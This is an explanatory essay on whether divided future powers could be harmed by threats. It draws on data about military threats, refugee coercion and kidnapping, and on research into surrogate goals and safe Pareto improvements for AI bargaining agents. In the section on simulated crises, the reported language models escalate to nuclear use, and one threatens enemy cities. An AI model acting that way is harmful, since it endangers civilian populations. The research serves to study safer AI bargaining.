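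A singleton wouldn't need to look like a government. Bostrom describes a superintelligent one that people would hardly notice, because it only enforced a few background conditions such as security. If rival powers built a system to enforce a ban on threats, and none of them could resist it, they would have created something very similar while remaining independent in most other respects. They would then have to worry about who controlled the system, since anyone who could search every computer and punish every power could also make demands.

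## What does the record of real threats show?

How strictly rival powers would need to police one another depends partly on how often threateners carry out their threats, which game theory alone can't determine. Researchers have counted real threats by states and kidnappers, and have begun to test how AI systems behave in simulated crises. Nobody has studied threats against simulated minds. The nearest real cases are those in which someone pressures a government by mistreating people it feels responsible for.

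### States that threaten force

Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change, such as giving up territory or ending a policy already in force, and threatened military force if it refused. He left out threats made during a war and threats against rebels or terrorist groups. He counted a threat as successful if the target voluntarily met the main substance of the demand, which happened in 87 cases, or 41%. Threats meant to stop a state from acting seem to work somewhat more often. He cites two studies that put their success rate at 50% and 59%, though he warns that the cases may not be comparable.

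In the other 123 cases the target refused or complied only in part, and the threatener had to decide whether to follow through. Sechser recorded whether the threatener used violent force and whether the target suffered at least 100 deaths, but he reports no totals for either. Totals would be hard to interpret anyway, because some threateners use a little force early to show they are serious, others are bluffing, and a few hope for a refusal. In July 1914, for example, Austria made harsh demands on Serbia because it wanted a pretext for war.

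A state that carries out a military threat may also get what it demanded. In 1990 Saddam Hussein rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait, and the United States and its allies then drove his army out. Almost three in five of the threats in the dataset involved territory, which an army can seize. Tormenting simulated minds would gain a power nothing, so a state's readiness to invade after a refusal is weak evidence that a power would carry out that kind of threat.

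One might expect strong states to make the most effective threats, but Sechser found the opposite.

| Threats compared | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener has the larger military budget | 163 | 36% |
| Threatener has the smaller military budget | 47 | 60% |
| Threatener has nuclear weapons and the target doesn't | 33 | 18% |
| All other threats | 177 | 46% |
| Threatener mobilises troops or holds manoeuvres | 162 | 50% |
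| No such demonstration | 48 | 12.5% |

These simple comparisons don't control for other differences between the cases. A weak state probably makes a threat only when it has good reason to think the target will yield, while a strong one can risk a threat that may fail. The nuclear figures are also weaker evidence about nuclear threats than they seem. Nuclear-armed states had six successes against states without nuclear weapons, but only one, the Soviet threat against France during the Suez crisis, could plausibly have invoked a nuclear attack.

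The book chapter *Standoffs* covers more than 200 threats of the same kind (probably mostly the same cases) and likewise finds that nuclear-armed states coerce no more successfully than others. It explains this by arguing that a nuclear attack would harm the attacker too much for the threat to be believable unless the attacker's own survival were at stake. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find that 30% of attempts at nuclear coercion succeed, and they expect attempts to do better when the coercer can inflict far more nuclear damage than its target. If the harm to the attacker is what makes nuclear threats weak, their poor record is little reassurance about threats to create suffering, because a power tormenting simulated minds on its own computers would poison no land and lose no soldiers.

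The dataset also contains few threats between major powers. It has 242 pairs of threatener and target, counting each threatener separately when several acted together, and only 20 of those pairs involve one major power threatening another. Most of the evidence concerns strong states threatening weak ones or weak states threatening each other.

### Why would a target defy a threat it believes?

Half of the threats that came with troop movements failed, even though such movements presumably make a threat more believable. Sechser lists several explanations from other scholars: people hate losing what they already have, yielding in public is humiliating, and giving in may invite further demands. He has argued elsewhere that a threatener's strength can make the target less willing to yield, because it raises the stakes for the target's reputation.

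A target therefore has to judge whether refusing will bring on the harm and whether conceding will prevent it. Suppose Bob thinks there is an even chance that Alice will press the button if he refuses to pay $1,000. Refusing then costs him $5,000 on average. If he also thinks there is a 45% chance that she will press it after he pays, paying costs him $5,050 on average, which is the $1,000 plus 45% of the $9,000 he has left. So he should refuse, even though he takes her threat seriously, because paying would reduce the risk too little to be worth $1,000.

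A stronger threatener may have more credible threats but less credible promises to stop. That would fit the poor record of strong states, although we can't use the table to distinguish this explanation from the others.

It isn't clear how much a threatener could gain by offering better assurances. The Stanford thesis *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* draws on more than 124,000 archival documents to list every verbal threat and military mobilisation that American presidents used to compel another state from 1970 onwards. The results cast doubt on existing theories about assurances, reputation and costly signals.

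### Refugees as leverage

Some governments create, manipulate or merely threaten refugee flows to win concessions from another government. In *Weapons of Mass Migration*, the political scientist Kelly Greenhill distinguishes two ways of doing this. One is to threaten a country with more people than it can accommodate. The other is a kind of blackmail that exploits the country's legal and moral commitments to people fleeing violence, persecution or hardship.

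According to Hemispheres' *Book Review* (2026), Greenhill identified at least 56 attempts to use displaced people for coercion between 1951 and 2006, about one a year, and in nearly three-quarters of them the target met at least some of the demands. The Working Immigrants blog post *Threatened population expulsions as a strategy of conflict* (2021) adds that these attempts involved well over 40 displaced groups. In the 1990s, for example, Vietnam obtained aid from the European Community and the United States by threatening to let more people leave. In an interview with E-International Relations (2023), Greenhill described Turkey's repeated attempts since 2015 to use Syrian refugees to extract political and economic concessions from the European Union.

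Unlike the 41% for military threats, this much higher success rate includes partial successes. Researchers also have to infer whether a government meant to coerce anyone, which may be easier when the target visibly gave something up.

These cases also suggest that victims can suffer even when a threat succeeds. If a government drives people from their homes to have something to bargain with, those people have suffered before the target answers. Threats can therefore succeed often and still do a great deal of harm. Likewise, if a power had to create some suffering minds to prove that it could, it would have hurt them whether or not its target gave in.

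Refugees are an imperfect precedent for simulated victims because a government may pay to keep them out rather than to prevent their suffering. A government that only fears their arrival can solve its problem by closing its border, though this may leave the refugees worse off. A government that cares about their suffering can't protect itself this way, so its position is like that of a target who cares about simulated minds.

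### Kidnappers and ransom

Hostage cases give better figures on how often victims come to harm. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) uses public sources to count the Westerners whom terrorist, militant and pirate groups took hostage abroad between 2001 and 2016. The captors murdered 90 (about 8%) of at least 1,185 hostages from 32 countries.

A hostage's risk of being murdered depended heavily on nationality. Captors murdered 41 of 225 American hostages (18%) and 14 of 137 British ones (10%), but only 35 of the remaining 823 (4%). The American and British governments both refuse to make concessions to such groups, while several continental governments are known to pay. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. In Syria, ISIS released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages.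 It murdered three of its four Americans, and the fourth died in captivity.

Governments' refusal to pay may explain why kidnappers carry out their threats, but ISIS had other reasons to kill Americans, and New America accepts that the prominent role of the United States in the world accounts for some of the difference. A change in French policy allows a comparison within one country. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in the database came after the government resolved in 2010 to pay less often and attempt more rescues. But at least five of the twelve were connected with actual or threatened rescues, so the refusal to pay may not have been the main cause.

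The releases also suggest that conceding to kidnappers usually worked, which a target might doubt. Groups that beheaded some of their hostages still let most of the continental Europeans go. A kidnapper who hopes to collect more ransoms has a reason to keep his word, and those who pay can see whether he has. A power with simulated hostages might want the same reputation but would find it harder to earn.

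Researchers disagree about whether paying encourages more kidnapping. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions and modelled the number of kidnappings over time. For 2001–2013, they estimate that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978–2013, the estimated increase was 26% to 57%.

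New America, by contrast, finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. The United States had the most hostages, ahead of Italy with 148 and France with 143, and kidnappers seemed to operate in unstable countries and seize whoever was there. The raw counts don't show how many of each country's citizens were within reach. Both findings could be correct. If one government's ransom payment encourages kidnapping in general, it endangers citizens of every country, including those whose governments never pay. A government that refused to pay would then mostly protect other countries' citizens. The same free-riding problem would weaken any attempt by rival powers to stand firm against threats.

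A kidnapper's chances of getting away also matter. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas* describes how captors killed two Americans and a Belgian shortly after a broadcast of the American president's remarks, and says the killings sealed the no-concessions policy "in blood". It adds that kidnappers in hiding could kill their hostages and disappear, whereas hostage-takers surrounded in an embassy could not. Kidnapping in Latin America later declined because governments destroyed the kidnapping groups, often with great brutality, so the decline doesn't show that refusing ransoms deters kidnappers. A power holding simulated minds on secret computers would be more like the kidnapper in hiding, except that its enemies would know who was responsible.

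### AI systems in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities, and a player's action didn't have to match its announcement.

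In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Payne could observe the opponent's next move after 268 nuclear moves, which ranged from mentioning the weapons to using them. The opponent de-escalated 25% of the time, and 18% of the time once a model had used a nuclear weapon. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to where they had started, which made up about 7% of choices.

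One exchange comes close to a threat of mass suffering. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, Gemini threatened to launch its missiles at the other side's population centres unless that side stopped all operations. GPT-5.2 never threatened civilians and tried to confine its nuclear strikes to military targets. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, which was escalated to all-out war by a rule that randomly made some moves more severe to simulate accidents.

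The rules of the game account for some of this aggression. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The prompts also encouraged aggression. One included the claim that appearing weak would make a model's allies defect, and another that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. A model that made concessions would usually have lost, and no real population suffered if it refused to make them.

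Even so, the models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in an open-ended crisis, neither side went beyond nuclear warnings in 40 turns. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game, but in games with a deadline it used nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters of the games. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rated each other's threats as highly credible, and their game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Payne concludes that credible threats can speed up a conflict instead of deterring it, though that comparison depends on one game for each pairing.

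A larger test produced less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varying the country and wording and asking every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could advise a state not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of their answers, depending on the model, but nuclear use in under 2%.

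GPT-5.2 was in both tests, so the choice of models can't fully explain the contrast. Models in the benchmark gave advice once, with no opponent and no score. Payne's models could escalate over many turns and were counted as having used nuclear weapons if they did so on any turn. The benchmark's fixed options also limited what models could propose. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

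Small changes could alter the advice. About 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. But all five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time, and one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, mixed nuclear and non-nuclear advice on 42% of the questions. A target would have little basis for predicting whether such a system would carry out a threat.

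Neither test shows what an AI system with its own aims and resources would do. The models played a part the prompt assigned them, and they may have drawn on the large Cold War literature in their training data. Payne also expected newer versions, which might behave differently, to replace his three models soon. His games do show that when a scoring system rewards escalation, capable models can keep escalating without considering even a token concession.

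### Threats that leave no record

All these counts miss the threats that work best. Sechser's dataset includes only explicit demands, so it omits governments that give way at a hint, and a database built from public sources may omit a family that quietly pays a ransom. If one silent success went unrecorded for every threat in Sechser's dataset, the true success rate would be about 70% instead of 41%, and the harm per threat would be lower than it looks. On the other hand, governments often make no threat when they expect a refusal, and the counts miss those cases too.

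Selection can even make a cause appear to have the opposite effect. Sechser describes Fearon's argument that deterrence appears to fail more often where an alliance is strongest, because most potential attackers avoid a country with a firm protector and those that do challenge it are unusually determined. Something similar may explain the poor record of nuclear-armed states, if their weaker opponents settle most disputes before anyone makes a threat.

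It is also uncertain which features of the record would apply to future powers. States that threaten war risk their own soldiers, and kidnappers risk capture. A power that could torment simulated minds safely might follow through more often than either. It might also not make the threat if it found that few targets cared.

The record is too short to reveal much about rare catastrophes. In Sechser's dataset, nuclear-armed states made 33 threats against states without nuclear weapons, and none ended in a nuclear strike. If each threat had carried an independent 5% chance of ending in one, the chance of seeing none would still have been about 18%.

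## Can threats be prevented or made harmless?

Rival powers could try to make threats unprofitable, or agree to outlaw them. Since 2016 a few researchers have worked on a stranger idea. They accept that some threateners will follow through, and try to ensure that nobody suffers when they do.

### Never giving in

If threateners know that a target never gives in, most have no reason to threaten it. But some may have committed themselves before they learned of the policy, and others may want to make an example of somebody.

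Suppose Bob faces a series of $1,000 demands, each backed by a threat to destroy $10,000 of his money. He loses $1,000 to each threatener if he always pays, and $10,000 to each one who goes ahead anyway if he never pays. Refusing is better only if it deters more than nine in ten would-be threateners. With a threat of mass suffering, the harm might be a million times worse for the target than the concession, and refusal would then have to deter all but one in a million.

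A policy of refusing to give in to threats also makes threateners worse off, so they may punish targets who adopt it. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, points out that this punishment would harm things the target already cares about, because only that could discourage the target from adopting the policy. But he says a strong commitment to refuse might still be valuable.

A target could instead refuse just often enough to make threats unprofitable. Alice gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $500 if she has to press the button, so she loses money on average if he refuses more than two-thirds of the time. If she demanded only $10, he would need to refuse only about 2% of the time. This policy deters a calculating threatener just as well as total refusal, and it does less damage when it fails. If a threatener demands $1,000 regardless of Bob's policy, Bob loses about $7,000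 on average, compared with $10,000 if he always refuses.

### Bargaining rules that don't reward threats

The same approach works when two powers divide resources. In the earlier example, A and B had 100 units to share, and A could impose a loss of 45 on B at a loss of 5 to itself. Nash's solution gave A 70 units because of that threat. A threat-resistant rule would start from what each side would get if neither tried to hurt the other. Here both would get nothing, so the rule would divide the 100 units equally.

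B could enforce this rule without A's agreement. If A demands 70 and is bound to carry out its threat if refused, B can accept with a probability slightly below 73%. A then gets slightly less than 50 on average, so it does better to ask for 50. But if A demands 70 anyway, B gets about 10 units on average, compared with 30 if it had given in, and A carries out the threat more than a quarter of the time.

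In 2022, a writer using the name Diffractor introduced the ROSE value on the Alignment Forum as one attempt to work out a threat-resistant division for games in general. Any such rule needs a way to tell threats from ordinary self-interest, and rivals who disagree about which is which may see each other's fair offers as extortion and refuse them.

### Outlawing threats

Powers could also agree on a rule and punish anyone who broke it. But in their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that anyone could draw a clear line or get everyone to accept it for long.

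The example of A and B suggests why a ban would be hard to agree on. It would reduce A's share from 70 units to 50, so A would accept it only in return for something else, or because it feared being the weaker side later. If both had the weapon, they would split the units equally, so a ban would take nothing from either. Powers would agree to a ban most easily when they were evenly matched, or before any of them knew who would have the advantage. But a power that later found a new way to hurt its rivals would gain by leaving the agreement.

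A narrow ban on tormenting simulated minds, whatever the purpose, might be easier to enforce because nobody would have to decide whether a particular case was a threat, a reprisal or a failed trade. But threateners could still use other victims, and the powers would still have to inspect one another's computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless think people should try hard to prevent threats that destroy value, even at considerable sacrifice, because on many moral views a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the good in the future.

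### Giving the threatener something else to aim at

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at the center in 2016. Baumann published the first post about them in 2017 and coined the term. Eliezer Yudkowsky arrived at a similar idea independently.

Suppose B cares about simulated minds and leaves its bargaining to an AI system. B changes the system so that it wants to prevent the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across (the example in Baumann's post) as much as it wants to prevent the torment of a million simulated minds. B then lets A inspect the change. If A wants a concession, it can now get it just as well by threatening to make the sphere, and it will do so if making the sphere is even slightly easier than tormenting a million minds.

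B's system gives in exactly as often as before. If it refuses and A carries out the threat, A makes a platinum sphere. If this happens with five threats in a hundred, A makes five spheres instead of tormenting five million minds. B still loses whatever it concedes, so surrogate goals don't prevent extortion or stop extortionists from growing stronger.

For this to work, the change should leave the threatener neither better nor worse off. If A found the sphere harder to use, it would go back to threatening minds, or punish B for making the change. If A found it much easier, B would face more threats. This balance is hard to maintain. Making a platinum sphere is legal, for instance, while killing people isn't, and advances in mining could make platinum cheap.

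The surrogate goal also shouldn't distract the system from its other work. Platinum spheres of that size almost never occur by chance, so the system can normally ignore them. Baumann suggests making the system also care about the sphere's size, so that a threatener who wants to escalate will threaten to create a bigger sphere rather than to harm more people.

In a multipolar world, several powers may care about the same victims. For example, three powers might care about simulated minds and each adopt a different surrogate goal. A threatener would have to threaten three different things to put pressure on them all through these goals, while one threat against the minds would still reach all three. The powers would therefore do better to coordinate their surrogate goals. But each might prefer an unusual goal, because fewer threats would be aimed at it.

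Baumann thinks people would find it hard to adopt surrogate goals, though he mentions anger at the burning of flags or holy books as a possible, debatable precedent. Burning a flag can anger a country's people without hurting any of them. He expects surrogate goals to suit AI systems better, since designers could build them in from the start.

### The Demand Game

Safe Pareto improvements generalise this idea. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell.

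| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia: army, demand | Bobbesia: army, refrain | Bobbesia: no army, demand | Bobbesia: no army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, refrain | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army, whatever the other does, so both raise one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war that leaves each with −3.

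The two parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions. They can't predict what the commissions will do, but they can change their instructions. Each parliament tells its commission not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choice with the same apparent payoffs, so they should make the same demands as before. If both demand the desert, each side's real payoff is 1 instead of −3.

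If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time (the game's symmetric equilibrium), war would have broken out in one case in 16, and each country would have received 0.75 on average. The new instructions raise that average to 1. The improvement is "safe" because it doesn't depend on those odds. Neither country loses anything if the commissions never clash, and both gain a great deal if they always do.

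Oesterheld and Conitzer need two fairly weak assumptions. The commissions must ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does, and they must play two games with the same structure in the same way. The practical difficulty is making each parliament's instructions apply only if the other parliament gives matching ones. If Aliceland disarmed alone, Bobbesia would take the desert and leave Aliceland with −5.

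Surrogate goals are a special case of the same idea, with the platinum sphere in place of the unarmed clash. DiGiovanni gives another example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a simulated war whose result both sides accept if bargaining fails. He also mentions single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent.

### Will the threatener aim at the new goal?

A threatener may know things about its own situation that the target doesn't, such as whether it has plenty of platinum, or allies who would abandon it if it tortured anyone. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener that knows how hard each threat would be to carry out and chooses the easier one. The target can only guess, so to be fairly sure of deflecting the threat, it has to make the surrogate threat noticeably easier to carry out, which strengthens the threatener's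 bargaining position.

In Baumann's example, the difficulty of each threat follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. If the threat is fully credible, his formulas give these results.

| Average advantage of the surrogate threat | Chance that the threatener aims at it | Average extra concession |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

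Whether the extra concession is worthwhile depends on how bad the executed threat would be. Suppose threateners carry out 1% of threats, and an executed threat against the original goal would harm the target by 1,000 units. An advantage of 2 then saves the target 9.2 units per threat on average, in exchange for conceding about one more unit. If the harm were only 50 units, the target would lose more than it saved at every level of advantage in the table. Surrogate goals therefore make most sense against the most extreme threats. But even an advantage of 2 would leave 8% of threats aimed at real victims.

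The threatener must also believe that the target cares about the new goal. People usually infer what others value from what they do, but a good surrogate goal affects almost nothing the target does. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes this as a tension between making the surrogate goal credible and keeping it from interfering with the target's other goals. The target could spend resources hunting down platinum spheres to prove its sincerity, but that would be wasteful. Baumann's preferred solution is to build AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

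A also has to be able to confirm by inspection that the surrogate goal will last. Once B's system cares about the sphere, it has a reason to delete that goal or protect the sphere with another surrogate. Yudkowsky thought this defeated the idea. Baumann replies that the system could also care about keeping its new goals, or follow an updateless decision theory and treat the sphere as important because that was the best policy from the beginning. If A still isn't convinced, it threatens the minds as it would have anyway, so a failed surrogate goal needn't leave B worse off.

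### Would safety make everyone bolder?

People may take more risks when the consequences are milder. Once Aliceland's parliament knows that a clash will no longer mean war, it has reason to want a more aggressive commission. In the parliament's real payoffs, making an unarmed demand yields 1 instead of 0 if Bobbesia also makes a demand, and 2 instead of 1 if Bobbesia refrains. If both parliaments appoint aggressive commissions, they still avoid war. But the same commission might later face a third country that never joined the arrangement and has a real army.

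With surrogate goals, B might be tempted to refuse more threats because nobody would get hurt. A would then find that threatening the sphere doesn't work and return to threatening simulated minds. B might do this unintentionally. If powers with stubborn negotiators kept more of their resources, other powers might copy them without asking why they did well.

As a partial answer, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying the commissions according to the modified payoffs. A commission that loses money whenever both sides make demands has as much reason to avoid a clash as it would have had to avoid a war. But the parliament can still choose who sits on the commission.

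DiGiovanni thinks a power will join only if joining doesn't lead its rival to demand more. He considers two standards for this. Under the first, the rival must demand the same as it would if the power had stayed out. Under the second, which is stricter, it must demand the same as it would if it had known in advance that the power would stay out. Suppose a rival would demand 60% whether or not the power joined, but only 50% if it had known in advance that the power would stay out. Its demand of 60% meets the first standard but not the second. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether the stricter standard is necessary.

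Timing may matter for the same reason. B's system will take its aversion to the sphere into account when deciding how stubborn to be if it has already adopted its surrogate goal, but not if it adopts the goal afterwards.

### Would each power want to join?

An arrangement that benefits everyone can still fail if each side insists on a different version of it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) studies players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. If their original choices would waste value, the programs can renegotiate an outcome that is better for both players.

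DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use a program that can renegotiate, and can expect at least as much as it would get from the efficient outcome that is worst for it. In Clifton's version of Chicken, a driver who swerves alone gets −1 and each driver gets −10 in a crash. With renegotiation, neither driver would get less than −1, so a failed negotiation would be no worse for either side than giving in. DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this minimum, so the players may still have much to disagree about.

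DiGiovanni's agenda lists some weak points in these results. The proofs assume that the players commit independently, although unpublished work suggests this may not be necessary. Each player must believe that rivals who refuse to take part won't bargain harder against those who do. Each must also be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, which is much harder than checking whether a country has an army. He adds that one of the paper's algorithms needs changing because it makes an unconditional offer that a rival could exploit.

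Powers could also rule out these arrangements by accident. Two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before seeing what the other had done. Or developers might sensibly forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve a change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human, though the developers would have to trust the system to recognise such a case.

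### Can AI systems learn to do this?

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal, with burning money as the substitute for harm. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the money it would have spent on spreading the rumours. A model with the surrogate goal should give in equally often in both versions.

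Researchers tested ways to give a model a surrogate goal on 101 scenarios. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, worked best, and a three-step method came close. In that method, the model detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

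The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody made a threat, the method changed the models' choices by at most about 1% to 5%, depending on the model. The fine-tuned model's choices changed by about 9%.

These results are encouraging for a simple task, but the models are old. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and their other tests included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The models could only give in or refuse. A real target might also fight back or call in an ally, and it is less clear what the matching response to a surrogate threat would be in those cases. The experiment also tested only the target, so it doesn't show whether a threatener would believe the new goal was real and direct threats at it.

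The models' ordinary behaviour also caused problems. In early trials, some seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test meaningless. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to tell them not to. A system that would pay to stop a stranger from baking pineapple pizzas already has many surrogate goals that its owner didn't choose.

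DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test models for commitments that would rule out such improvements. When it announced a course on the subject, it estimated that the total work in this area amounted to about two and a half full-time jobs.

### What a target can do alone

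A target can adopt a policy of refusing threats, always or at random, without anyone's permission. For the policy to work, threateners only have to learn of it in time and care about the odds that a threat will succeed. A target can also adopt a surrogate goal on its own. The threatener doesn't have to promise anything, but it must believe the target has the goal and find it at least as convenient to threaten as the original one.

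Oesterheld and Conitzer show that some other safe Pareto improvements also need only one side to change its instructions. In their example, two robots share a resource. The first has an incentive to steal it, so the second guards it closely, which slows them both down. The first robot's owner can forbid theft and adjust the robot's goals so that it otherwise bargains as before. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource, and both owners gain.

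Bans and the Demand Game's disarmament need both sides to take part. Rivals who can't read each other's instructions might still cooperate through promises they can check later, the approach of *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). An outsider with enough influence could also help. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the theory to someone, such as a mediator, who decides which game two others will play. That person can sometimes tell that one game is safer than another without predicting how the two would play either.

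All these methods assume the threatener wants the concession more than the harm. A power that enjoyed tormenting simulated minds would have no reason to threaten to create a platinum sphere instead.

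## Do threats offset the worst cases that divided power removes?

The main reason to want power divided is the risk of a single ruler who enjoys causing suffering. Threats could offset the benefit of division by causing as much suffering on average as such a ruler would, or by making an equally extreme outcome just as likely. A divided world might contain more suffering on average than a unified one and still be much less likely to produce the most extreme outcome.

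### A cruel controller

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) uses "malevolent" for people with very high levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Its main examples are Hitler, Mao and Stalin. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Mao took pleasure in watching torture. After the 1944 attempt on his life, Hitler had the plotters hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly.

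These men all had foreign rivals and eventually died. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin who controls the whole Earth, commands obedient AI systems, and can upload his mind to live forever. He might come to control everything his machines could reach, with nobody left to restrain him.

Losing foreign rivals would matter a great deal because, according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, internal protest has never overthrown the most totalitarian and fanatical regimes. Stalin and Mao stayed in power until they died, and foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Neither death nor a foreign army could remove an immortal ruler of the whole world.

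It is hard to say how likely a sole controller is to be cruel. Althaus and Baumann suspect that malevolent people are overrepresented among leaders, because such people crave power and have traits that may help them get it. But Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may notice these traits in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in others. Some autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Atatürk in Turkey, also governed relatively well.

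A controller could also cause terrible suffering out of conviction. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* notes that fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, possibly including everyone who rejects their ideology. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey in six countries that asked whether humans should build a hell of endless torment for evil people if none exists. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of participants agreed, and also said elsewhere in the survey that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% gave all three answers.

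These figures are weak evidence of what anyone would do. The researchers recruited people online, kept only 1,084 of the 3,082 who took part, and found that many of the people they kept contradicted themselves. Most people who give such an answer would presumably never act on it. But a sole controller with obedient machines could act without persuading anyone else to help.

AI might let a small group seize power through manipulation, with little bloodshed. This would widen the range of people who might try, so the winner could be less brutal than Lenin or Mao. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that fanatics and malevolent people might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup. But a malevolent fanatic with absolute power might create orders of magnitude more suffering than an ordinary flawed ruler.

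### The average and the extreme

An example with invented numbers shows how division changes the danger. Suppose a sole controller has a 1% chance of being cruel, and would then spend 10% of all resources on cruelty. The expected share of resources spent on cruelty is 0.1%, and there is a 1% chance that the share exceeds 5%.

Now suppose ten equal powers hold the same resources, each with a 1% chance of being cruel. A cruel power would spend a tenth of what it has on cruelty, which is 1% of the world's total. The average share spent on cruelty is still 0.1%, but it exceeds 5% only if at least six of the ten powers are cruel. There are 210 ways to pick six powers out of ten, and the chance that any particular six are all cruel is one in a trillion, so the chance of passing 5% is about 2 in 10 billion. This assumes that cruelty in one power doesn't make cruelty in the others more likely.

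Division alone therefore leaves the average unchanged and almost eliminates the extreme case. If there is a 5% chance that executed threats consume another 1% of all resources, the average rises to 0.15%, and the chance of passing 5% rises to only about 1 in a billion.

| World | Average share spent on cruelty and executed threats | Chance that the share exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 0.1% | 1% |
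| Ten powers, no threats | 0.1% | 2 in 10 billion |
| Ten powers, 5% chance that threats consume 1% | 0.15% | 1 in a billion |
| The same threats, but each power is half as likely to be cruel | 0.1% | Less than 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten powers, 1% chance that threats consume 6% | 0.16% | 1% |

The last two rows show what it would take to break even. For the average to return to 0.1%, division would have to halve cruelty, not just spread it out. For the extreme case to return to 1%, there would have to be a 1% chance that threats consumed more than 5% of all resources. More frequent small threats wouldn't be enough, because even if threats were certain to consume 1% of resources, the chance of passing 5% would be only about 2 in 100 million.

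A power with a tenth of the world's resources would have to spend more than half of them on a threat to pass 5% of the world total by itself, which is hard to imagine if it only wanted a concession. It is easier to imagine a general breakdown in which all ten powers had committed in advance to carrying out their threats and each spent 6% of its resources doing so, making the total 6%. Anyone who favours division because it prevents extremes should therefore worry most about commitments that could trigger one another, as alliances helped to spread war in 1914.

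### Would division make powers less cruel?

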